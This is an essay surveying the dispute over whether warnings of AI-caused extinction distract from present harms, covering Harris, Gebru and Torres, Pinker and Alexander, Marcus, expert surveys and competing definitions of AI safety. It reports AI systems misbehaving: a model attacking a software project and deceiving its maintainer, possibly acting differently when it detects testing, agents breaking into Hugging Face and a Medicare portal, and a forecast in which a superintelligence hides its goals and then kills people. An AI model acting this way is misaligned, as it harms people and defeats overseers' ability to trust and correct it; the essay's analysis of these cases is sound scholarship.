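As a matter of logic, this reply is plainly correct. The best answer to it comes from critics who take long-term risks seriously themselves. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argue that the trouble lies in how longtermists compare harms. Suppose a funder can either lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion or prevent a thousand wrongful imprisonments. If the funder counts only the eight billion people now alive, the first option saves

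8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 lives

on average, and many people would choose to prevent the imprisonments. Now suppose the funder also counts a million billion people who might live in the future. The same tiny reduction is then worth a million lives, and hardly any present harm can compete. In such a calculation, as Loi and colleagues put it, "one framework is designed to override the other".

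Whether someone can give weight to both kinds of harm depends on how they count each one. Loi and colleagues' objection barely affects Bengio's argument, which doesn't require counting future generations. The objection is powerful against a strict longtermist, particularly since the one-in-a-billion figure would itself be a guess. Loi and colleagues add that some people don't think benefits elsewhere, however large, can cancel out a violation of basic rights. Anyone who takes that view will reject the calculation, but would still need a way to decide what to do about a risk of everyone dying.

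Loi and colleagues also describe a route to catastrophe that they think longtermists neglect. Violations of human rights weaken democracies, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. They suspect this route gets little attention because it is harder to model than a machine with the wrong goals, but concede that the suspicion needs empirical research. If they are right about the route, longtermists have reasons of their own to care about present harms.

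None of this settles whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Researchers have since studied that question with experiments and counts of published papers.

### "Existential for her"

On 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the Bletchley Park summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the US embassy in London. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" She asked the same about an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*).

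Harris used "existential" to describe the ruin of one person's life, while the summit's organisers used it to describe the end of humanity or of its prospects. Her question would fail as an argument about which harm is larger, since extinction would kill the abused woman too.

The argument is stronger as a point about whom people have in mind when they discuss safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes Harris to be asking "safety for whom?", and compares the "humanity" of existential risk to the S in "S knows that p". Philosophers write as if S could be anybody, and feminist critics ask who S is. Similarly, "humanity" has no particular language or income, and someone who thinks only about harms to humanity would not look for a Spanish-speaking voter in Texas who can't get an answer. Hanna and Bender's article describes many such people, including contractors who label disturbing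 material so that chatbots won't produce it, and writers who fear being rehired at lower rates to fix scripts written by a machine.

Gebru goes further and alleges intentional concealment. She told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with "no humans involved", and called this part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on". Her claim would need its own evidence. The more modest claim doesn't depend on it, because people can overlook low-paid workers without anybody planning it.

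It doesn't matter who S is in the case of extinction, because everyone dies. But it does matter for most of the related risks and policies. A disaster that killed a hundred million people would probably hit some countries much harder than others, and so would halting AI development to prevent it. People who speak for humanity still have to say who would bear those losses.

Critics of the focus on existential risk often quote Harris's question, but she wanted AI safety to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including extinction. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger "the very existence of humanity", and that these threats were "without question" profound. In the same speech, she announced an American AI Safety Institute and $200 million from charitable foundations for causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

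### A safe system can be unjust

Suppose a company uses AI to sort job applications, and the system rejects a woman for reasons that correlate with her sex. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, discusses this kind of failure in *AI Safety: Necessary, but Insufficient and Possibly Problematic* (2024). On the narrowest understanding of safety, a system is safe if it does what its makers expect, which engineers achieve by testing for bugs. But this system may have no bug, since nobody asked it to check its reasons for hidden links to sex or race. On a somewhat broader understanding, a safe system also resists hackers, but nobody has hacked this one, so it could pass both kinds of test and still reject women for such reasons.

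In Deepak P.'s view, the fault is that the system doesn't reflect what the public now regards as fair. Somebody has to notice this before it can be corrected. The obvious person is the applicant, but she usually has to prove her complaint, and the proof is inside a system that gives her no reasons. He therefore thinks safety is of little use to her without transparency. He separates three things a developer might disclose: the code and training data, the system's objectives (such as cutting costs), and the reasons for each decision. The applicant most needs the reasons. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety results with the government, which would not have helped her.

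He fears that companies will use the word "safe" as a "veneer" for products such as racist policing software, discriminatory insurance pricing and programs that set gig workers' pay too low, but he gives no example of a company that has done so. His evidence that safety talk has already weakened regulation is also thin. He points out that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act mostly used "safety" for the safety of people, alongside their health and fundamental rights, while a December 2023 press release referred to ensuring that AI itself "is safe". But a press release is not a law, and the same sentence included a promise of AI that "respects fundamental rights and democracy".

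The basic argument holds even if these predictions don't come true. Wang makes the same point with two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination as a safety matter, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and still cause the harms covered by the other.

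Deepak P. calls safety "necessary" in his title, and he describes the applicant's case as misalignment, a term he borrows from the researchers he is criticising. He objects to using "safe" in a narrow sense when the word gives broad reassurance to anyone who hears it.

### The ancestry of the idea

Gebru has also attacked the ideas behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres trace this ambition to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward, in different ways, to technology transforming the human species. Rationalism here means a largely online community devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruists try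 to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. One personal link is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres also claim that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain common among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

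An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and introduced the statistical idea of correlation five years later, and people who investigate discriminatory software routinely use correlation. Many of those who warn of extinction also did not reach their view through transhumanism. Bengio, for example, changed his mind because of ChatGPT.

People can still use an idea's history to decide where to look for mistakes. Eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of intelligence, and "superintelligence" is easy to picture as a point further along that scale. If an argument about AI relies on that picture, someone should check whether the picture is accurate. An idea's history also matters more when its proponents ask the public to trust their judgement than when they set out an argument anyone can examine.

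Both sides tend to overlook that the TESCREAL argument is aimed above all at people who want to build AGI. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, Torres compares effective altruists with "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, and finds their visions of the future "more or less identical". But Yudkowsky and Soares don't want anyone to build superintelligence with current methods. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. The two pairs are closer to each other than either is to OpenAI on whether companies should be building general systems now.

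### Who gets the blame

The argument intensified again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) criticised such claims in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He wrote that AI needed urgent legislation because of fraud, sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cited Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, for the view that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, "whether intentionally or not".

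Ball notes that alarm can also work as salesmanship, but he doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of bad faith. His more original complaint is that when people talk about a rogue AI, they stop asking what the company did wrong. Many journalists wrote that the system that attacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue", which to Ball made it sound like a "silicon serial killer". He prefers the explanation of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball says the operators could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention.

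Raji and Dobbe found the same mistake in coverage of the Uber crash in Tempe. Ball is right that companies shouldn't escape blame by describing their products as forces of nature. But people who worry about losing control can accept everything Mitchell says. They expect any loss of control to involve human carelessness, and an inattentive operator is no protection against a system that acts quickly. Mitchell's explanation also doesn't cover the hacks that happened after OpenAI added safeguards.

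In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate and says that the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not "the numbers or probabilities". Framing affects whom regulators investigate and what they ask, but it can't show that a danger is small. If Hubinger's estimate were even roughly right, fraud and copyright would not be the most pressing reasons to legislate. Ball's order of priorities therefore depends on the estimate being far too high. He evidently thinks it is, since he wrote in September that the number "seems plucked out of thin air", which is an argument about probabilities.

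## The case that the danger is exaggerated

Ball doubted that any evidence supported Hubinger's 10%, and this doubt is the main objection for another group of critics. They think warnings of extinction are wrong or far too confident, whether or not those warnings draw attention away from other issues.

Few of these critics believe AI is harmless. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) called most "doomer" scenarios "preposterous", but his subtitle begins "The dangers of AI are real". ("Doomer" is a mostly derogatory word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction.) Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, signed the pause letter of March 2023 but not the statement on extinction two months later, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). In October 2026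 he warned that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough, according to Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*. After an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the real danger from AI was mundane.

Outright rejection of the warnings is rarer. President Trump and David Sacks, who advised him on AI, have dismissed them, and Yann LeCun comes closest to doing so among leading researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that LeCun thinks the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Most other skeptics disagree with Hinton and Bengio about how bad things could get and how soon.

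### Intelligence and the wish for power

In the autumn of 2026 Pinker argued publicly with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system hides its real goals while it cures most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this scene and noted that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three.

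One of Pinker's objections is to the idea of superintelligence itself. He thinks doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to machines, and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. A machine that had read every chemistry paper would still have to test a new compound to find out whether it worked.

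Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, he wrote, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass people. He added that abilities tend to go together. Psychologists have found this in people, other primates and rats, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

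Alexander also pointed to Pinker's failed prediction. In a 2022 debate, Marcus had noted that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 could do the sum, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Critics who dismissed the danger because they expected AI to remain unintelligent were wrong about its abilities.

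Pinker's point about experiments still holds, but it only limits how quickly a machine could gain power and doesn't rule out that it would. The warnings don't depend on an omniscient machine either. Bengio's argument requires only a system that matches the best AI researchers.

Pinker also asks whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, one of three questions that Shermer (2026) lists in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker had answered that being clever is different from wanting something, and that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to conquer. The people he is criticising mostly agree. Hinton and Bengio worry because control helps with almost any goal, whether or not a system has ambitions of its own. To answer them, Pinker would have to show that developers can reliably train systems not to seek control for that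 reason.

His general complaint is about method. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes, he accused people who worry about AI of building long chains of reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". The arithmetic can be on his side. Six steps that each look 80% likely give

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

so a conclusion that felt close to certain has about a one-in-four chance of being true. But disaster may have several routes. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give

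1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27,

and here a danger that seemed small each time turns out to be large. Whether a list of steps makes extinction look likely or unlikely therefore depends a good deal on how someone draws it up.

The machines would also need people, at least at first. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the exchange, Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. In *AI 2027*, the machines end this reliance by covering prairies and icecaps with their own factories and solar panels before they kill anyone. Pinker's safeguard would no longer work once such factories existed, but people would almost certainly notice them being built.

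### How would everybody die?

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (September 2026) responded to a television interview in which Coxon had said that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus accepted Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and defended him against attacks on his character. But he doubted that people who build AI know much about war or how the world works outside their own field.

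Marcus then supposed, for the sake of argument, that machines are trying to take over, are superintelligent, and can't simply be unplugged, though he doesn't believe this of today's systems. Even then, he argued, someone has to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being, and he says he has never seen anyone do so with "nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knows is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he praised as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found its account of the extinction weak.

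He is right that a disaster could kill most people without causing extinction. A plague that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive, some of them on remote islands. For humanity to go extinct, something would have to keep hunting the survivors, which is why drones go after the people in bunkers and submarines at the end of *AI 2027*.

Yudkowsky has long answered such demands by comparing the problem to chess, where anyone can predict that a far stronger player will win, even though nobody can predict the moves. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that something can't happen because we can't imagine how. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with nearly all the world's factories, weapons and land. Chess also has an agreed definition of winning, while an AI's victory could mean taking control of a government or killing eight billion people,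 which is much harder.

For this reason, Marcus's argument works much better against extinction than against other disasters. It does little, for example, to rule out a permanent loss of control that left most people alive. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, and in his headline he denies only that AI will kill everyone by 2030.

### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) doubt the speed of AI's effects on society more than their size. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organisations can change only so fast, and that this will hold back AI's effects more than any limit on the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in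 April 2025, where "normal" covers inventions as important as electricity.

Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They accuse many AI executives of ignoring such bottlenecks on the assumption that superintelligence will remove them. They say some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption, and therefore see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and would instead ask how to make drug trials faster without making them less safe.

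If AI can act on the world only through slow organisations, people should have time to notice a danger and respond. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts in which everything happens within months, but it is less reassuring about harm that needs nobody's permission. Unlike a company that wants to sell a drug, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for a regulator or anyone else. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want a wide range of defences and call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of them.

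Many short timelines assume recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each generation of systems helps to build a better one. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If that gap persists, AI research will speed up less than scores on checkable tasks suggest. But developers have released several stronger models since, so the result is weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

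### Earlier scares

Alice Marwick, who studies social media, used the word "technopanic" in 2008 for the alarm about sexual predators on MySpace, an early social network. People who apply the word to AI see a familiar pattern in which the public fears the worst from a new technology and the worst doesn't happen. In a 2018 essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker placed fear of AI at the end of a long list of feared catastrophes that included overpopulation, resource shortages and nuclear war. He warned that false alarms are themselves harmful. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union fed the nuclear arms race, and fear of weapons that Saddam Hussein did not have helped to justify the invasion of Iraq.

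These examples are good evidence that governments can do terrible things because of an exaggerated threat, but weaker evidence that the next threat is exaggerated. If twenty alarms about the end of the world each had a one-in-seven chance of being right, all twenty would still turn out false nearly 5% of the time, so a record of twenty false alarms can't by itself rule out odds that high for the next one. The record is also biased, because if an alarm had come true, nobody would be left to count it. And nuclear war is an odd item on a list of groundless fears, since the weapons exist and governments have come close to using them.

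In September 2026, *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) repeated the comparison. But Covid killed at least seven million people, and someone can think that governments overreacted to it while accepting that the disease was real.

*Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a report by the British House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, took a more careful sceptical view. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated. The committee thought it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within ten. It was less sure about smaller catastrophes, and thought a disaster with thousands of British deaths was unlikely within three years but could not rule one out.

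The three-year forecast runs until February 2027 and looks likely to hold. But most of the people the committee disagreed with could have accepted it. In 2023 Bengio expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, so the disagreement was mainly over the ten-year forecast, which has more than seven years left.

### Where the experts part

Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews.

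| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
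| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The first and third figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought both that catastrophic risks were overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are consistent, and Marcus holds roughly the same position.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a tool that its users can control and switch off, while those in the other expect future systems to be more like agents with drives of their own. The least worried respondents also knew the least about the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that survival and control help with almost any goal. Field concludes that better explanations might help. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about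 it, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

Only one in ten of the people Field contacted took part in his survey, and he recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme. The safety researchers' average scores are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions behind those scores. The survey is useful for showing which beliefs go together, but much less useful for estimating how many experts hold them. The published percentages show how many respondents agreed with a statement, and are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

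*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, used several language models to analyse the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many prominent AI researchers have appeared. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, filling in premises that the speakers had left unstated. They classified each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

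Koçak and colleagues used the models to identify 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, left out pairs from the same speaker, and used the models to judge whether someone could consistently hold both conclusions in each of the remaining 9,182 pairs. The answer was no for 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships.

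The speakers rarely disagreed about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block attacks by other AI systems, as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects countermeasures to follow each new threat. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex program in history without a single bug.

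Guests on one podcast are a poor sample of experts, and language models did most of the judging. Still, the result suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about forecasts and claims about cause and effect, rather than about what they want. This helps explain why the dispute lasts, since much of the evidence that could settle those questions doesn't exist yet.

### What a percentage can show

Pinker, quoted by Robbins, calls Alexander's figure and others like it "moods with decimal points". Narayanan and Kapoor made the same complaint more systematically in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate that of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have no past cases and no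 such theory, so they have to rely on judgement.

The answers can also depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the survey behind Bengio's 5%, asked some researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second outcome is one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but a group with settled views would not produce this result.

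Waiting won't do much to settle the dispute either. Hinton gives a 20% chance of catastrophe within twenty years, which leaves an 80% chance that the period passes safely. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives that outcome 99%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptic by only about five to four.

A stated probability still shows what the person giving it believes. Hubinger's "more than 10%" shows that he considers extinction a serious possibility, so it is fair to ask why he still works at Anthropic. Stating a probability also lets people apply Price's principle to their own beliefs. But LeCun's near-zero estimate is a judgement too, and nobody has a better method for arriving at it.

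Readers can test forecasters on their predictions about intermediate developments. Pinker's guess about GPT-4 was wrong, and anyone who trusts his judgement about AI should take that into account. *AI 2027* makes dated predictions about the next few years, and readers can check them as the dates pass and trust its other forecasts less if they are wrong.

### Evidence from 2026

Researchers tested some of the steps in 2026. In October, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, reported that a test had gone wrong in July, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such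 an attack would be harmful. Evidently, a system can recognise that an act is wrong and do it anyway, without any desire for power.

Sceptics can point out that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, and that no harm resulted. Newer Claude models also attacked less often. However, their output was more likely to state that they were being tested, so test detection may explain some of the improvement.

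In December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The testers had again removed the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, this is rapid progress in a dangerous skill, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will stay a manageable tool because its abilities are limited.

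The best evidence that the danger is exaggerated comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. AI models' high scores on written biology tests had suggested that they might help beginners much more.

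The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI might have multiplied success on a typical task by anything from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also dated from mid-2025, and the results don't cover experts or an AI system that directs its own laboratory equipment.

These results each bear on part of Bengio's calculation. The cyber tests are evidence about what AI systems can do, the July incident about whether they pursue harmful ends on their own, and the biology trial about how much AI would help someone who wanted to cause a disaster. None of them measures how well the world's defences would work or whether survivors of a disaster could recover. The outcome could be very different with the safeguards on and people defending the network.

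Even a result that bore directly on extinction would not yield a probability on its own. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if AI were going to cause extinction than if it were not. Suppose the cyber results were three times as probable in the first case. Someone who began with a 25% chance of extinction would move to 50%, while someone who began with 0.1% would move to about 0.3%. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they would still be far apart. The three is itself a guess, since nobody has seen any worlds of the first kind, and a sceptic could argue for a number close to one.

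## The case for one broad meaning of safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the term should mean all work on preventing harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm. They say the definition matters because the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them politicians treat as experts. A ministry that wants advice on AI safety, for example, can't wait for people to agree on the odds of extinction before it decides whom to invite, and its choice will depend on what it takes the term to mean.

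### Three conceptions

Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and use of AI systems. Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if". A study of biased lending therefore qualifies, as does a study of whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown.

Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if they saw it, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these researchers often don't act on it. The two draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a *manifest* concept, the one people believe they are applying, and an *operative* concept, the one that guides them in practice. For example, a music society that says it welcomes all musicians but has only admitted violinists has a broad manifest concept and a narrow operative one.

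On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini see signs of this view in Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, and then added that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Another of their examples comes from researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, who wrote in 2021 that safety research aims to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks".

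They chose these quotations themselves and didn't count how common each usage is. Some of their readings are also debatable. When Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote about "AGI safety", they took him to be describing the whole field, though he may have meant only part of it.

Their third candidate is the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Safety engineers identify the ways a system could do harm, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend changes. On this view, AI safety can include work on biased lending as well as bioweapons, because the field is defined by its method and not by the size of the harm. This conception would exclude Bostrom's philosophical arguments about superintelligence, as well as proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used in training.

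### What the concept is for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which of the three concepts would be best to have. They think a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI causes.

They argue that only the aim of preventing harm unites the central projects. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and little of it has a special connection to catastrophe. A language model can produce both bomb-making instructions and hate speech because its training text contained both. Some of the catastrophes that worry people are also larger versions of familiar harms. If AI permanently deprived people of political power by undermining democracy, for example, that would be an extreme form of something misinformation researchers already study. A concept broader than the Safety Conception would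 fail because it would include projects that don't aim to prevent harm and have nothing else in common.

For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. In the first, funders choose projects by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult people according to how much they know about preventing harm. The second counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third counts all harm but accepts only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to do best, because the other two will sometimes turn down a project that would have prevented more harm than the one they accept.

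They also describe a kind of gatekeeping under the Catastrophic Conception. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a present-day model, but only one writes that the result will carry over to more powerful systems. Only that team would count as doing AI safety. The researchers who add such a claim will usually be those who already think AI safety is about catastrophe.

The gatekeeping argument is convincing, but the comparison of communities is close to being true by definition, since a community that always picks the most useful project will beat one that does so under a restriction. The comparison doesn't show whether people who adopted the broad definition would choose that way. It also leaves out other fields. Cardiologists don't fund cancer research, and cancer patients are no worse off for it as long as oncologists exist. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about political advice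 is stronger, because a government that has set up a panel on AI safety may not set up another on AI ethics.

### A wrong deadline in Michigan

The chatbot that gave a Michigan district's registration deadlines as later than they really were shows how the three conceptions differ in practice. Suppose a team wants to find out why this happened and prevent it from happening again.

| Conception | Is the project AI safety? | Whom would a government consult? |
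|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes, because the error could cost someone their vote | Election officials, misinformation researchers, the chatbot's engineers, groups that help Spanish-speaking voters |
| Catastrophic | Only if the team can link the error to a future catastrophe | Experts on loss of control or AI-assisted weapons |
| Engineering | Yes, if the team uses engineering methods | Safety engineers |

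Under the Catastrophic Conception, the team could still apply for safety funding to correct a wrong date, but it would have to defend a forecast that chatbots might one day mislead enough voters to destroy democracy.

Safety engineers would handle part of the case well. They would treat the missed deadline as a hazard, use the 5.9% rate of seriously misleading answers to estimate how often it might happen, and perhaps make the chatbot link to the official election website. But a sociologist who interviewed voters about why they trusted the chatbot wouldn't count as doing AI safety, even though she might discover that nobody clicks the link.

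Even the Safety Conception leaves out some important questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that problems of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Someone might object to millions of citizens learning how to vote from a private company, even if all its answers were correct. Justice for people AI has already harmed is a separate goal too, so what the company owes a voter who missed the deadline is not mainly a safety question. Transparency is also a separate goal when people value it for its own sake. The job applicant in Deepak P.'s example may have a right to know why a program rejected her, even if the answer would protect nobody else.

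Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave these questions to other fields without dismissing them, and they allow a project to belong to several fields at once. But a government that consulted only AI safety experts, even in the broad sense, would still lack some of the people it needs.

### How present harms could become existential

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division between the two kinds of concern a mistake. They argued that people who worry about the distant future should care about today's policies and research directions, because these could significantly affect what happens later. They also argued that people who work on privacy and bias could benefit from the other side's forecasting and contingency planning.

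*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) points out that some writers use "near-term" to describe the capabilities of AI systems, while others use it to describe effects on society. People who confuse the two can overlook the long-term effects of existing AI. For example, a government that installs a face-recognition network this year might still be using it to stay in power in 2060. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed abandoning the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many leading experts now think the supposedly long-term danger could arrive this decade.

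In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the most developed attempt to connect present harms with extinction. She calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster, as in Bostrom's paperclip story. Her alternative is *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

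Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust any source of news riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story contains no superintelligence, and each problem might have been manageable alone.

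Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities, but invented ones can show how the mechanism works. Suppose a healthy society has a one-in-1,000 chance of never recovering from such a blackout, and that distrust, unemployment and fragile markets each triple that chance. Any one of them alone raises the risk only to three in 1,000. All of them together give

0.001 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 0.027,

or nearly 3%. A regulator who assessed each problem separately would see three increases of 0.2 percentage points and miss most of the danger.

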